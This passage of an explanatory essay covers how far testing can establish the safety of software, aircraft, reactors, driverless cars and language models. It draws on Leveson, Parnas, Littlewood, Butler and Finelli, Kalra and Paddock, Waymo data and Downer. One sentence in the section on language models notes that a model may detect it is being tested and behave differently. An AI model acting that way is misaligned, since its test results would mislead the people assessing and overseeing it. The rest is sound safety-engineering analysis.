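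Leveson advised keeping safety-critical programs simple while the science developed, and keeping protective devices that don't depend on software. The Canadian utility Ontario Hydro had obtained a licence for a computerised shutdown system for a nuclear reactor. The system had about 6,000 lines of code, few enough for engineers to apply formal verification. The shutdown system then under review for the British reactor Sizewell B had 100,000 lines, which she considered too many for such methods. The makers of the Therac-25, a radiation therapy machine, had removed the usual hardware interlocks and relied on software instead. Between 1985 and 1987 the machine gave several patients massive overdoses, some of them fatal.

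Leveson argued most carefully for the parallel between boiler plugs and N-version programming, in which several teams write the same program separately and the computer takes the majority answer. Engineers had borrowed the idea from hardware, where identical parts fail at random and seldom together. For software, it works well only if the teams make different mistakes, and Leveson cited a series of experiments, including some of her own, that cast doubt on whether they do. She also complained that people blame operators too readily, citing an Air Force study of 681 in-flight emergencies in which crews recovered from equipment and maintenance faults in 659 cases and made errors in only 10.

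Leveson had less support for the idea that a science of software would do for programs what the study of steam and metals did for boilers. Her main example was the parser, the part of a compiler that works out the structure of program text. Programmers built each parser by hand until a mathematical theory of grammars let them generate parsers automatically. The theory succeeded, but parsing is an unusually well-defined task. Leveson thought much of the missing science concerned human error in writing software, and research on people at work may not progress the way metallurgy did.

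The boiler figures also complicate her history. She relied on Burke's account and wrote that scientists did not understand how boilers generate steam until well after the middle of the century. By then the explosion rate on the western rivers had fallen a long way. Better science may have been necessary for the very safe boilers of the twentieth century, but craftsmen made considerable progress without it.

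### Why some practices improve faster

The economist Nelson (2002) asked in *On the Uneven Evolution of Human Know-How* why computing and parts of medicine had advanced so quickly while teaching and business management had barely improved. Money explains part of the difference, but many problems stay unsolved even where a solution would be very profitable. Technologies that advance quickly usually have a strong applied science behind them, and Nelson argued that the science is strong because people can experiment with the technology.

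In such fields, people do much of their work in a laboratory or a wind tunnel rather than in real use. This helps only if they can separate the technology from its surroundings and the results still hold when they put it back. The design therefore has to withstand whatever varies in practice or be shielded from it. Other people must also be able to repeat the trial and get a clear result reasonably soon. Even then, some trials in real use remain necessary.

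Teaching meets these conditions poorly. A method may succeed in an experimental school and fail elsewhere, because nobody can specify exactly what the first teacher did or control what happens in the pupils' homes. Any lasting effects may also take years to appear. By contrast, lime juice prevented scurvy in sailors long before anyone knew about vitamins, and a ship's captain could repeat the treatment without understanding it. Good trials can therefore produce progress before a theory exists, as they did for steamboats.

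Nelson called his account a conjecture, and its support comes largely from examples, one of which is out of date. He named breast cancer as a disease that had resisted decades of effort, but death rates from it in the United States have fallen considerably since 1990. It is easy to mistake slow progress for none, as the model of design complexity also suggests.

Boilers fit his account almost perfectly. Steam at 100 psi pushes as hard on an iron plate in a Philadelphia quarry as it does on the Mississippi. An engineer who bursts a small boiler can use the stress formula to predict the pressure at which a large one will burst. The trial takes hours, and nobody disputes the result. The quarry tests could not reproduce the behaviour of crews and owners, who had a financial reason to override safety devices and get more work out of the engine. Congress addressed that behaviour separately in 1852,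 by requiring a safety valve in a locked case and letting inspectors license engineers.

Neural networks meet some of Nelson's conditions even better than boilers do. A developer can make exact copies of a network and run them millions of times without hurting anyone. The results are much less certain to carry over to real use, because people will ask a general-purpose model things that no tester thought of. If Nelson is right, limiting where a system operates should also speed up progress in verifying it, since testers would have fewer situations to reproduce.

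### Where the comparison breaks down

A boiler has a short specification, which is to hold steam at a stated pressure, and it fails in only a few ways. The pressure may be too high, the water too low, or the metal weak or corroded. The physics behind these failures is the same for every boiler and doesn't change over time.

The pressure test also depends on a property that most software lacks. A boiler that holds 165 psi will hold every lower pressure if its condition hasn't changed, so one test covers the whole working range. A neural network has no comparable worst input. A network that correctly handles a crowded street at night can still make a mistake on an empty one at noon.

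Regulators could also limit a boiler's working pressure. Congress capped it at 110 psi, which made the engineers' task easier by reducing the load the boiler had to withstand. Improved pumps and wrought-iron ends changed the machine, while the annual test was an advance in method. So even in this favourable case, verification didn't simply catch up with an unchanged technology. The cap was temporary, and power stations now run boilers at more than ten times that pressure, which is good evidence that the limit on safe pressure was methodological. But the process was slow. The first explosion on an American steamboat happened in 1816, 99 years before ASME published its code.

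Boilers are also a biased example, because people who want to show that dangerous technologies become safe choose them knowing that they did. Operators abandoned hydrogen passenger airships after the *Hindenburg* burned in 1937. Nelson's examples of teaching and management are useful counterweights too, since people worked on both for a century and made little progress. A list of successes can prove that methods sometimes catch up, but estimating how often they do requires choosing the technologies before looking at how they turned out.

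## How much testing can prove about flight software and driverless cars

An inspector could vouch for a boiler after one pressure test because a boiler that holds a high pressure will also hold every lower one. In *Software Aspects of Strategic Defense Systems*, Parnas (1985) explained why one test can't cover a program in the same way. He wrote the paper's eight essays when he resigned from a panel that advised the US government on a planned shield against nuclear missiles. He resigned because he believed that nobody could make the shield's software trustworthy.

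Parnas argued that traditional engineering mostly deals with things that behave continuously, so a small change in input produces a correspondingly small change in output. An engineer who has loaded a beam with 10 tonnes and with 12 tonnes knows roughly how far it will bend under 11, as long as the load stays within the beam's normal range. The blog Wordyard (2007) compares this to a radio's volume knob, where someone who has heard two settings can predict everything in between.

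A program moves between separate states instead. Software that handles altitudes of 9,999 and 10,001 feet correctly may fail at exactly 10,000, because a programmer wrote "more than" where she meant "at least". Engineers can test every state of a device that has only a few. A computer chip has a huge number, but it consists largely of copies of small circuits that engineers can test exhaustively. Programs have far more states and, as Brooks also noted, very little repetition. Parnas called this "a fundamental difference that will not disappear with improved technology", so he considered the limit intrinsic. He thought engineers could partly remedy the problem by building programs from small modules that people can analyse completely and by reasoning about programs with mathematical logic.

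Many neural networks compute continuous functions, but continuity helps less than it might seem to, because the output can still change very steeply. IEEE Spectrum describes 2013 research in which changes to individual pixels, invisible to the naked eye, made an algorithm stop recognising a school bus.

### Counting trials without a failure

A tester who can't predict what happens between her tests can still run the program many times and count the failures, without looking at how it works inside. Littlewood (2000) points out in *The Problems of Assessing Software Reliability* that the uncertainty about when a program will fail comes from how people use it, since nobody knows when an input that triggers a fault will next arrive. It therefore makes sense to speak of a failure rate, even though programs don't wear out and a faulty one will fail whenever the same circumstances recur.

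Suppose the program fails with probability *p* on each trial, and the trials are independent. The chance of *n* successes in a row is then (1 − *p*)^*n*. The tester can rule out any value of *p* that would make her run of successes very unlikely, say less than 5% likely. The borderline value satisfies

(1 − *p*)^*n* = 0.05, so *n* = ln 0.05 / ln(1 − *p*) ≈ 3/*p*.

The approximation works because ln 0.05 is about −3.0 and ln(1 − *p*) is very close to −*p* when *p* is small. Statisticians call the result the rule of three. If *n* trials produce no failures, we can say with 95% confidence that the failure rate is below 3/*n*. The buyer of the multiplication program therefore needed about 3,000 trials to support a claim of one error in a thousand.

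For 99% confidence, the number of failure-free tests needed is 4.6 divided by the target failure probability, instead of 3 divided by it. Littlewood calculates that 4,600 failure-free demands on a reactor's protection system would support a claimed failure probability of one in a thousand, and 46,000 would support one in ten thousand. Engineers ran a test on that larger scale for the Sizewell B reactor, so the method is usable when the requirement is modest.

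Littlewood and Strigini's *Validation of Ultrahigh Dependability for Software-Based Systems* (1993) uses a Bayesian argument, which starts from a prior opinion about the failure rate and revises it using evidence. If the tester initially treats all failure rates as equally likely, a system that has run for *t*₀ hours without failing has a *t*₀/(*t*₀ + *t*) chance of surviving another *t* hours. A system that has run for a year without failing therefore has an even chance of surviving another year. To be 99.9% sure that it will survive the next year, the tester would need 999 years of failure-free running.

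### A million years of flight tests

Aircraft software has to meet far stricter requirements than a reactor's protection system. In *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, NASA researchers Butler and Finelli (1993) considered a computer system that may fail with a probability of one in a billion during a ten-hour flight. Its mean time to failure has to be about ten billion hours, so a tester running one specimen would wait an expected 1.14 million years for the first failure. Running ten thousand specimens in parallel would cut this to 114 years, but they thought projects could rarely afford more than ten. A single failure is also a poor basis for an estimate. By the rule of three, one specimen would have to run for about 3.4 million years without failing to give 95% confidence that the system meets the requirement.

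Even if the failure rate falls steadily as developers fix bugs, reaching the rate they need could take tens or hundreds of thousands of years. Butler and Finelli extrapolated this trend from data on six programs. In program A1, the failure probability per input fell from 0.98 after the first bug to 0.0008 after the sixth. The fitted trend implies that each removal cuts the failure rate to about a quarter, so each new bug takes about four times as long to find as the one before. A flight computer that processes ten inputs a second would have to fail on fewer than about 3 in 10¹⁵ of them. Program A1 would reach that level after 23 removals, and finding the 23rd bug alone would take 340,000 years. For the other five programs, finding the last bug that must be removed to reach that level would take between 45,000 and 680,000 years. These figures also assume that the trend continues at failure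 rates too low for anyone to check.

Littlewood found the same diminishing returns in the debugging of a command and control system. Between the 40th failure and the 130th, total testing time rose almost twelvefold, but the mean time to the next failure rose less than fourfold. Testers tend to find the faults that show up often and miss the rare ones. In data on nine IBM products, about a third of the faults were so rare that each would appear once in 5,000 years of running. A program with a thousand of these faults would still fail about once every five years, and removing any one of them would barely change that rate.

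### Why separately written versions don't help

N-version programming, which takes the majority vote of separately written programs, seems to let testers calculate ultra-high reliability that they can't measure directly. Suppose each of three versions fails once in a million executions, a rate testers can measure. If the versions fail independently, each of the three possible pairs has a 10⁻⁶ × 10⁻⁶ chance of failing together, so two versions fail together about three times in 10¹² executions. At one execution a second, this gives a failure probability of about one in 100 million per hour.

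But the multiplication is valid only if the failures are independent. Without that assumption, the three versions could fail together with any probability from zero to about one in a hundred per hour. In the best-known experiment on the question, Knight and Leveson ran 27 versions of a program on a million inputs and found far more joint failures than there would be if the versions failed independently. Programmers make similar mistakes, and Littlewood adds that even versions written by separate teams would tend to fail on the same inputs, because some inputs are harder than others.

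A tester could instead measure how often the versions fail together, but that rate must also be ultra-low, so she faces the original problem again. Butler and Finelli give an example in which each version fails once in 100,000 hours. If the versions failed independently, they would fail together about once in ten billion hours. If they actually failed together once in ten million hours, a hundred years of testing would probably reveal no joint failure, and the tester would wrongly believe the versions were independent. Experiments suggest that several versions are more reliable than one, but nobody can say how much more in a particular case.

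### Systems that people can test quickly

Butler and Finelli found an exception to their own conclusion. The expected testing time depends on how many inputs the system receives during a flight and how long each test takes:

testing time ≈ seconds per test × inputs per flight / permitted failure probability.

If every test takes a tenth of a second, a system that receives ten inputs a second needs 1.14 million years of testing. A system that receives one input an hour needs 32 years, and one that receives an input a month needs 16 days. They didn't think this helped with flight control, where the computer must respond many times a second. They also warned that slow systems usually take longer to process each input, and that someone has to check whether each answer is right.

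A language model comes much closer to this exception than a flight computer does, because its developer can run many copies at once. Three million conversations without a certain failure would support a claim that it happens in fewer than one in a million conversations. At a minute each, a thousand copies can finish them in about two days.

A failure rate of one in a million may be too high for a very popular service. At 100 million conversations a day, it would allow 100 failures a day. Getting below one a day would take about 300 million failure-free test conversations, which is a lot of testing but would not take a million years. Checking the answers is a bigger problem, because people can't read even three million conversations, and an automatic checker will miss some failures. If it catches only half of them, three million clean results support a bound of only one in 500,000.

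The biggest difficulty is choosing which conversations to test. The rule of three applies only if the tests come from the same mixture of inputs the system will receive in use. Littlewood stresses that a program's reliability is always relative to a particular environment, and that testers can't measure it in one environment and predict it for another. Suppose one real conversation in a thousand is of a kind the testers never included. The model might fail in all of those, so the overall failure rate could be as high as about one in a thousand even after a billion tests without a failure.

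Developers can replay old conversations to get a realistic sample, but people will find new uses for the next model, and some will try to make it fail. A model may also detect that it is being tested and behave differently. For language models, representative conversations are therefore much scarcer than computing time.

### Driving 275 million miles

Driverless cars have a great advantage here, since every mile on a public road is a representative mile, at least for that road. But fatal crashes are very rare. In 2013, American drivers covered nearly three trillion miles and 32,719 people died, or 1.09 per 100 million miles. Kalra and Paddock (2016), in *Driving to Safety*, a report for the research institute RAND, calculated how far driverless cars would have to travel to match that record. Their formula is the exact version of the rule of three:

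*n* = ln(1 − *C*) / ln(*R*),

where *C* is the confidence and *R* is the chance of covering a mile without a death. With *C* = 0.95 and *R* = 0.9999999891, the answer is 275 million miles without a single death. A hundred cars driving day and night at 25 miles an hour would need 12.5 years.

Kalra and Paddock expected the cars to have fatal crashes. One death would raise the required distance to about 435 million miles, and two to about 580 million. The table gives their results for three kinds of claim, all at 95% confidence.

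| Claim about the driverless cars | Deaths | Reported injuries | Reported crashes |
|---|---|---|---|
| No worse than human drivers (with no failures in the test) | 275 million miles | 3.9 million | 1.6 million |
| Failure rate known to within 20% | 8.8 billion | 125 million | 51 million |
| 20% better than human drivers (with an 80% chance of detecting this) | 11 billion | 161 million | 65 million |

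Smaller improvements take longer to detect. Driverless cars with a death rate 5% lower than that of human drivers would have to drive 215 billion miles before the difference became clear. The human death rate has also fallen since 1994, when it was 1.73 per 100 million miles, and better-designed vehicles may reduce it further.

Developers can run billions of simulated miles at little cost. But simulated miles have the same problem as test conversations, because programmers have to decide what happens in the simulation. In the IEEE Spectrum article, Koopman says that a company with 10 billion trouble-free simulated miles should still explain why the situations it left out would seldom occur.

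### Waymo's record

When Kalra and Paddock wrote, Google's test fleet had 55 cars and had driven about 1.3 million miles in autonomous mode. By the end of June 2026, its successor, Waymo, had come close to 275 million miles, having driven 271 million with nobody at the wheel in Phoenix, the San Francisco Bay Area, Los Angeles, Austin and Atlanta.

Waymo compares its crashes with the number that average human drivers would have had over the same distance in the same areas, and counts every crash regardless of fault. The table gives the results from Waymo's safety page and a Waymo blog post. The last two columns are approximate values calculated by dividing figures in the other columns.

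| Crashes involving | Reduction | Fewer crashes | Expected for human drivers | Waymo |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Serious injury or death | 95% | 55 | 58 | 3 |
| An airbag deployment | 82% | 357 | 435 | 78 |
| Any injury | 82% | 841 | 1,026 | 185 |

The difference between three crashes and 58 is too large to be luck. If the human benchmark is right, the reduction is about 85% even on a cautious reading of so small a count. The finding has also held up as the mileage grew. eWeek's *Waymo's Safety Stats Are So Good* reports that a peer-reviewed study of the first 56 million miles found 85% fewer suspected serious injuries, and Waymo (2026) reported 94% fewer crashes with serious or fatal injuries after 220 million miles.

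Waymo does the counting itself, but it relies on crash reports that it has to file with federal regulators. Its release notes (Waymo, 2025) list public data files with the miles driven in each place and the identifier of each crash report, so outsiders can check much of the work. The data on human drivers is less certain. Kalra and Paddock cite an estimate that 25% of injuries and 60% of crashes involving human drivers go unreported, which could make Waymo look worse than it is unless the benchmark corrects for this. But the human average includes drunk drivers, and some people may want a driverless car to match a sober, attentive driver.

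Quartz (2026) reports that analysts also have reservations because the cars travel only on city roads that Waymo has already mapped. The figures are therefore weak evidence of how the cars would drive on a mountain road in a snowstorm. Crash statistics also leave out incidents in which a car blocks an ambulance without hitting anything.

The record still can't show that Waymo's cars kill fewer people than human drivers do. The comparison combines deaths with serious injuries, so it doesn't give a separate death rate. At the 2013 national rate, human drivers would have caused only about three deaths over 271 million miles. If Waymo's cars were as deadly as human drivers, they would have a 5% chance of causing no deaths over that distance and a 20% chance of causing no more than one. The national rate may also be the wrong benchmark, since it includes motorcycles and motorways as well as city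 streets.

The large reduction in serious injuries makes a lower death rate likely, unless the rare crashes that kill people have different causes from the crashes that badly injure them. This could happen if, for example, the software has an unusual fault that matters only at high speed.

Showing that driverless cars are safer than human drivers may not take centuries, however. Waymo added about 50 million miles in the second quarter of 2026. If its cars really have one-fifth the death rate of human drivers, about 580 million miles would very probably be enough to show that they are safer, and at the current pace Waymo would reach that total around the end of 2027. Kalra and Paddock's estimate of 500 years was for a fleet of only a hundred cars driving the eleven billion miles needed to show a 20% improvement over human drivers.

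### Software updates

All of these calculations assume that the car stays the same. *Autonomous Vehicle Safety* (Jones, 2025), a mailing-list discussion, quotes a message in which Lorenzo Strigini defends Kalra and Paddock's conclusion but states explicitly that both the system and the way people use it must stay the same. Waymo's public data start in September 2020, and a company that is still developing its cars won't leave the software unchanged for six years.

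A repair can introduce a new fault, and the software's earlier record doesn't limit how bad that fault might be. Littlewood therefore recommends that engineers treat safety-critical software as a new program after each fix and count only its failure-free running since then. Suppose Waymo updated its software once a quarter and drove 50 million miles on each version without a death. Waymo could claim only that each version's death rate was below 6 per 100 million miles, a limit more than five times the human rate. The count would start again at the next update, so the company would never reach 275 million miles.

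Even under this strict rule, testing can provide useful evidence about less severe crashes. Human drivers would have about eleven crashes with serious injuries or deaths in 50 million miles, so a version that had four or fewer in that distance would very probably be safer than human drivers. Waymo could therefore check each version against this measure within a quarter.

Most engineers would find Littlewood's rule too strict for a small change, such as a new pick-up point. They might argue that a good record over many versions shows that the company's methods produce good software. Littlewood accepts that good methods matter, but notes that such a record describes the average version, and the next one may be worse. It is especially hard to say what an update to learned software has left unchanged. Aircraft makers avoid much of this problem by changing their designs slowly.

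### Artefact, method or demand

Better tools won't improve on the rule of three, because it follows from the arithmetic of counting. It would apply equally to boilers if inspectors knew nothing about steel and could only count explosions. But it limits only what people can learn by running a system and watching for failures. Proofs about a program, or an understanding of why it works, provide other evidence. Butler and Finelli concluded that people must either accept a failure rate high enough to measure or give up on establishing reliability by experiment, and found neither option "very appealing".

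Littlewood reports that the main protection software at Sizewell B was originally required to fail at most once in ten thousand demands. Experts agreed that the evidence supported a claim of only one failure in a thousand. When engineers re-examined the safety case for the whole plant, they found that this was enough and relaxed the requirement. The software had not changed, so the obstacle in this case was how strict the original requirement was.

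The plant also had a much simpler, hard-wired backup system, and Littlewood shows how a design like this can support claims that testing can't. Suppose the main system fails once in ten thousand demands, and there is a one-in-a-hundred chance that the backup contains any fault. If the two are independent, the pair fails on at most one demand in a million, even if a faulty backup always fails when the main system does. This independence is easier to believe than independence between two complex programs, because it concerns whether the backup has a fault rather than when it fails. The argument works only if the backup is simple enough that someone can be nearly certain it has no faults, so the designers have to plan for this when they build the plant.

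Bishop, in *Does Software have to be Ultra Reliable in Safety Critical Systems?*, also questions whether aircraft software must be ultra-reliable, since a failure doesn't always cause an accident. If pilots or other equipment can recover from nine failures in ten, the software can fail ten times as often without causing more crashes. In *A brief update on inevitable doubt* (2025), Strigini recalls that Littlewood began asking in the 1980s how Airbus salespeople had come to present a requirement of one catastrophic failure in a billion flights as a fact. Strigini says that people can often rescue such exaggerated claims by making them more modest and finding the evidence they need.

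The amount of testing needed, then, depends mostly on the claim being tested. Four million miles can settle a question about injuries, but the same car needs hundreds of millions to settle one about deaths. Whether the tests can be representative depends more on the system itself, or at least on how people use it. A general-purpose language model has no settled pattern of use to sample, but a bank that uses the same model only to sort its customers' letters can test it on last year's letters.

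## Why the safety record of jetliners does not carry over to reactors

Airliners very rarely crash because something on board has failed, even though no manufacturer can test a flight computer for a million years. John Downer, who studies technology at the University of Bristol, thinks the aviation and nuclear industries are much less alike than they look. *The Aviation Paradox* (Downer, 2017) reports that a manager involved in Chinese infrastructure argued at an expert forum on nuclear energy that the engineering and management practices that had made flying safe should do the same for reactors. Downer's argument follows an older dispute over whether good practice can prevent accidents in complex systems at all.

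### Normal accidents and reliable organisations

In March 1979, at the Three Mile Island power station in Pennsylvania, the pumps that supplied water to a reactor's steam generators stopped. Backup pumps started, but maintenance workers had left the pumps' valves closed. A relief valve opened to release pressure and then stuck open, but a light in the control room indicated that it had shut. The operators thought the reactor held too much water and cut back the emergency cooling, and about half the core melted.

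The sociologist Charles Perrow's book *Normal Accidents* (1984) is about cases like this one, in which several small faults combine in a way nobody foresaw. He argued that such accidents are inevitable, though rare, in systems with two properties. *Interactive complexity* means that parts affect one another in ways their designers and operators don't expect. *Tight coupling* means that one failure leads to the next before anyone can step in. A nuclear power station has both properties, whereas a university is complex but loosely coupled, since a cancelled lecture can wait until next week.

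Perrow didn't think better management would solve this. People running a complex system need the freedom to work out what is going wrong, but tight coupling leaves them so little time that they have to follow drilled procedures. He thought no organisation could provide for both. Extra safety devices may not help either, because they add interactions of their own.

Backups can also fail together. *When Failure is an Option* (Downer, 2009) describes a Boeing 747 that lost all four engines over the Indian Ocean in 1982. A 747 can fly fairly safely on one engine, and the industry thought losing all four was so unlikely that it taught pilots to treat signs of it as an instrument fault. Nobody had considered volcanic ash, which clogged all four. The engines restarted after the aircraft glided down out of the ash cloud.

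Todd La Porte, Gene Rochlin, Karlene Roberts and other researchers at the University of California, Berkeley, studied organisations that ran dangerous systems with very few accidents, including US Navy aircraft carriers, air traffic control and a nuclear power station. Jets on a carrier take off and land close together, near fuel and weapons, and many of the crew are young and will soon move on. The researchers found that crews trained constantly, had several people watch each critical step, and let even junior sailors stop a landing. Authority normally followed rank but shifted to the people with the most expertise when work got busy, so the crews seemed to manage the combination that Perrow had thought impossible.

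Each side chose evidence that suited it. Perrow started from accidents and the Berkeley group from organisations that had avoided them, so neither could say how often an organisation with good practices still has a disaster. Perrow's theory is also hard to refute, because if a power station has run safely for thirty years, he can reply that its accident hasn't happened yet.

The political scientist Scott Sagan tested both views against the history of US nuclear weapons in *The Limits of Safety* (1993). The case should have favoured the Berkeley group, because the armed forces can drill and discipline their staff more than almost any other employer, and there had never been an accidental nuclear explosion. But Sagan found a series of close calls. During the Cuban missile crisis of 1962, a guard at a base in Duluth, Minnesota, mistook a bear climbing the fence for an intruder, shot at it and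 raised the sabotage alarm. At an airfield in Wisconsin, faulty wiring caused the alarm to set off the signal for nuclear-armed fighters to take off, and an officer drove onto the runway to stop them.

Downer cites Sagan's finding that some of the close calls began with false signals from safety devices and backup systems in the missile-warning network, which nearly triggered nuclear wars. Sagan concluded that the record fitted Perrow's theory better. A defender of the Berkeley group could answer that somebody caught each of these errors in time.

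Perrow classed aircraft as complex and tightly coupled, but airliners have become extremely safe, which is hard for his theory to explain. Downer's explanation depends less on how a system's parts interact than on what engineers can know about the system.

### How airliners became predictable

Before a new airliner carries passengers, its maker must show that each safety-critical system will fail less than once in a billion flight hours on average. Engineers calculate this rate by testing components and multiplying the failure rates of duplicates as if they failed independently, which was not true of the 747's engines.

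The tests have a weakness that Downer, following philosophers, calls the problem of relevance. A test predicts what will happen in use only if it resembles use in every way that matters, and nobody can prove that they have listed all those ways. For example, to find out whether an engine can survive a collision with birds, engineers run it at full power and fire freshly killed birds into it from a cannon. They avoid thawed birds, which have lost moisture, but experts still argue about which species to use, how many birds to fire, and at what speed.

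Such disagreements hardly matter in most engineering, but they matter a great deal when the permitted failure rate is tiny. Downer, in *What Boeing's Door-Plug Debacle Says About the Future of Aviation Safety*, describes a "march of nines". To build a system that fails no more than once in 10,000 hours, engineers have to anticipate events that happen once in 10,000 hours. Each additional nine in the reliability figure, as from 99.99% to 99.999%, means anticipating events ten times as rare. Getting from 10,000 hours to a billion takes five steps, and somewhere along the way a reasonable belief about the system will probably turn out to be false. Downer calls the resulting failures "rational accidents", which is also the title of his 2024 book.

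Predictions about new airliners have usually been right, although this argument implies they should be worthless. Downer cites an estimate that a passenger would have to fly every day for 19,000 years to have a better-than-even chance of dying in a crash, which is a risk of about one in ten million per flight.

He resolves the paradox by arguing that regulators really rely on how earlier airliners have performed, not on tests and models. Once satisfied that the changes won't make a new airliner worse, they expect it to be about as reliable as its predecessors. An army similarly judges its rifles by how often they have jammed. This works only while conditions stay similar. When American soldiers took their rifles to humid Vietnam, much of the old data was no longer a good guide.

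The safety record of earlier airliners is evidence about new ones because manufacturers change their designs cautiously. Fly-by-wire controls, in which a computer passes on the pilot's commands, and new composite materials promised large fuel savings, but manufacturers waited until air forces had used them for decades. Military aircraft are far less reliable than airliners, and Downer thinks they serve as an unofficial test programme for civil aviation.

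Service experience also improves the design, because the industry investigates its failures thoroughly. Airliners have oval windows because two De Havilland Comets broke up in the 1950s after cracks spread from the corners of their rectangular ones. Pressure tests had not revealed the problem. Most lessons are even narrower, such as how metal fatigues around one arrangement of rivets in damp, salty air. A manufacturer that switched to a very different design could not apply many of these lessons.

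So engineers did overcome the limit on knowing an airliner's reliability, but only partly through better methods. Manufacturers also kept their designs conservative, passing up aircraft whose wings merge with the body, like the B-2 bomber's, even though such designs might fly further on less fuel.

### Too few reactors, and too many kinds

Downer considers reactors to need roughly the same reliability per hour as jetliners. If all of the roughly 400 commercial reactors that existed in 2011 had run since the mid-1950s, they would have accumulated about 200 million hours. By the rule of three, showing a failure rate below one in a billion hours takes three billion hours without a failure, which is fifteen times that total.

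Even those hours would be spread across different designs. Some reactors use pressurised water, others boiling water or gas, and each type has gone through generations that differ considerably. Builders then adapt each plant to the earthquakes and floods expected at its site. After Chernobyl and Fukushima, nuclear experts repeatedly said that the designs involved had little bearing on the safety of other plants. Downer points out that if one plant's accident is irrelevant to the safety of another, its years without an accident are irrelevant too.

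Nuclear regulators therefore have to predict reliability from tests and models, which aviation regulators only appear to do. At Fukushima, the safety assessment relied on mistaken assumptions about tsunamis and about whether the backup generators could fail together.

A short record can still be evidence against a strong claim. Downer cites an estimate of one serious meltdown in every 3,000 reactor-years. At that rate, a fleet of 400 reactors would have a meltdown every seven or eight years, compared with about every 285 years at a rate of one in a billion hours.

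The variety of reactors is partly a choice. France, for example, built 34 reactors of essentially one 900-megawatt type. But running all 34 for forty years without a meltdown would show only that the meltdown rate is below about one in 450 reactor-years. Standardisation helps engineers apply lessons from one plant to others, but it can't make up for the small number of plants.

### Concorde and the 737 MAX

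If Downer is right, a radically new airliner should be less safe than its makers predict, even when experienced companies build it. Concorde cruised at more than twice the speed of ordinary jets and needed a new wing shape, heat-resistant alloys and a nose that moved so the pilots could see the runway. It flew from 1976 to 2003 and had one fatal crash, near Paris in July 2000.

Concorde crashed once in 27 years, but only 14 of the planes entered service, and they made about 50,000 flights in total. If Concorde had been as safe as an airliner with a fatal crash risk of one in ten million per flight, the chance of any fatal crash in 50,000 flights would have been one in 200. At a risk of one in a million, it would have been one in twenty. The crash is therefore fairly good evidence that Concorde was less safe than ordinary jets, though a single crash isn't enough to tell by how much. One contributing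 factor was that Concorde's engines shared housings, which the rules forbid in other jetliners. Its Soviet counterpart, the Tupolev Tu-144, made 55 passenger flights and crashed twice during its lifetime.

The Boeing 737 MAX is harder to reconcile with Downer's account, because it was the latest version of an aircraft that had been flying since 1967. Two crashed, one in October 2018 and one in March 2019, killing 346 people. Boeing had fitted larger engines further forward and added software that could push the nose down when a single sensor gave a false reading.

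This partly supports Downer, since the fault was in the new part, but it also exposes a weakness in reasoning from similarity. An airline saves money on training if its pilots can treat a new aircraft as the one they already fly, so Boeing had a commercial reason to present the change as small. Downer accepts that regulators can never define exactly what counts as a "light modification". They depend on the manufacturer's judgement, and he thinks Boeing's has deteriorated. He cites the MAX crashes and the panel that blew off another 737 MAX in January 2024, apparently because bolts were missing.

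That may well be true, but it makes the theory less useful for prediction, because an outsider can't measure the culture of the company about to change a design as easily as the design's flight hours.

### Objections and a rival explanation

Some historians of engineering think worries about the relevance of tests are overdone. Walter Vincenti described engineering as a practical discipline that seeks usefulness rather than truth, and Edward Constant observed that "most of our stuff works most of the time." Downer agrees about most engineering, but replies that claiming a rate of one failure in a billion hours means claiming near-certainty, so a doubt that would be trivial elsewhere can undermine the claim.

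A more specific objection is that airliner designs may not be so stable. Slayton and Spinardi (2016) found that many aviation engineers regarded the move to composite materials as a radical innovation. Downer answers that this shows how conservative the engineers' standards are. His answer is clever, but without an agreed measure of design stability, a defender of the theory could always describe a successful aircraft's design as cautious.

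Bloomfield and Rushby give more credit to analysis. They say assurance requires near-complete understanding of how a system works, what its hazards are and how the designers have dealt with them. This understanding makes later evidence count for more. After *n* hours without failure, testing alone gives only an even chance of another *n*. But if analysis has already made engineers 95% confident that the system contains no dangerous fault, then according to Bloomfield and Rushby, another 10*n* hours without failure are likely.

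The tests don't have to cover the aircraft's whole working life either. In the first year only a few aircraft will fly, for perhaps 100,000 hours in total, and 10,000 hours of testing can support that. The first year's experience then supports a longer period with more aircraft. Five tenfold steps lead from 10,000 hours to a billion, provided that nothing goes wrong.

Downer and these two engineers agree that service experience is indispensable, but they disagree about where the initial confidence in a new model comes from. Downer thinks it comes mainly from the record of earlier models. An ordinary new airliner has both a good analysis and a long line of predecessors, so its success can't show who is right. Concorde had extensive analysis but no close predecessor, and its crash is weak evidence for Downer's view.

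Both sources of confidence are weaker for learned components. Engineers lack a near-complete understanding of these components, so the tenfold bonus may not apply. A new type of network also has no long service record.

### From requirement to code to test

Engineers show that they understand aircraft software by documenting how its code relates to its requirements. Suppose the software must give a warning when the aircraft is below 500 feet with its wheels up. Engineers refine this requirement into a design, then into a line of code that checks both conditions, and link each stage to the one before. They also trace the links from the code back to the requirement. If some code serves no requirement, such as an unused library function, they have to show that it can do no harm.

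Goodloe, in *Assuring Safety-Critical Machine Learning Enabled Systems*, explains how testing fits into this chain. Under DO-178C, the guidance for aircraft software, tests of the most critical programs must make every decision come out both ways and every condition within it both true and false. Each condition must also be shown to affect the decision by itself. Three tests are enough for the wheels warning:

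- low with the wheels up, which should set it off
- low with the wheels down, which should not
- high with the wheels up, which should not

Ten conditions joined in the same way need only eleven tests, although they have 1,024 possible combinations. If tests derived from the requirements never reach some piece of code, either a requirement is missing or the program does something nobody asked for.

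With a trained network, this chain breaks near the top. Goodloe, a NASA researcher, asks what the specification of a hummingbird would be, apart from gigabytes of pictures of hummingbirds. Engineers can require a network to recognise a hummingbird, but they can't divide that requirement into smaller ones and identify the weights that satisfy each.

Measuring how much of the program the tests have reached doesn't help much either, because the code that runs a network is mostly arithmetic and has few decisions in it. Testers can instead easily choose inputs that activate every unit, but they learn little from this about whether the network recognises birds.

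Some learned components avoid this problem because engineers already know how to specify their tasks. Goodloe's examples include collision avoidance, which conventional software can also do. Engineers can also monitor a learned autopilot in flight to check that it stays inside a permitted area, but no comparable monitor can check that a network correctly identified a bluebird. Goodloe recommends concentrating on systems that people can specify, which would exclude many of the perception tasks where engineers most want to use machine learning.

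### What aviation authorities have settled by late 2026

SAE International and EUROCAE, which write aviation standards, formed a joint committee on AI in 2019. Its draft standard, *ARP6983 / ED-324* (2025), covers only models that engineers train in advance on labelled examples and then leave unchanged. Aviation grades software from level A, where a failure could be catastrophic, to level E, where it would not affect safety. The draft covers nothing more critical than level C, where a failure could significantly reduce safety margins but should not by itself bring down the aircraft.

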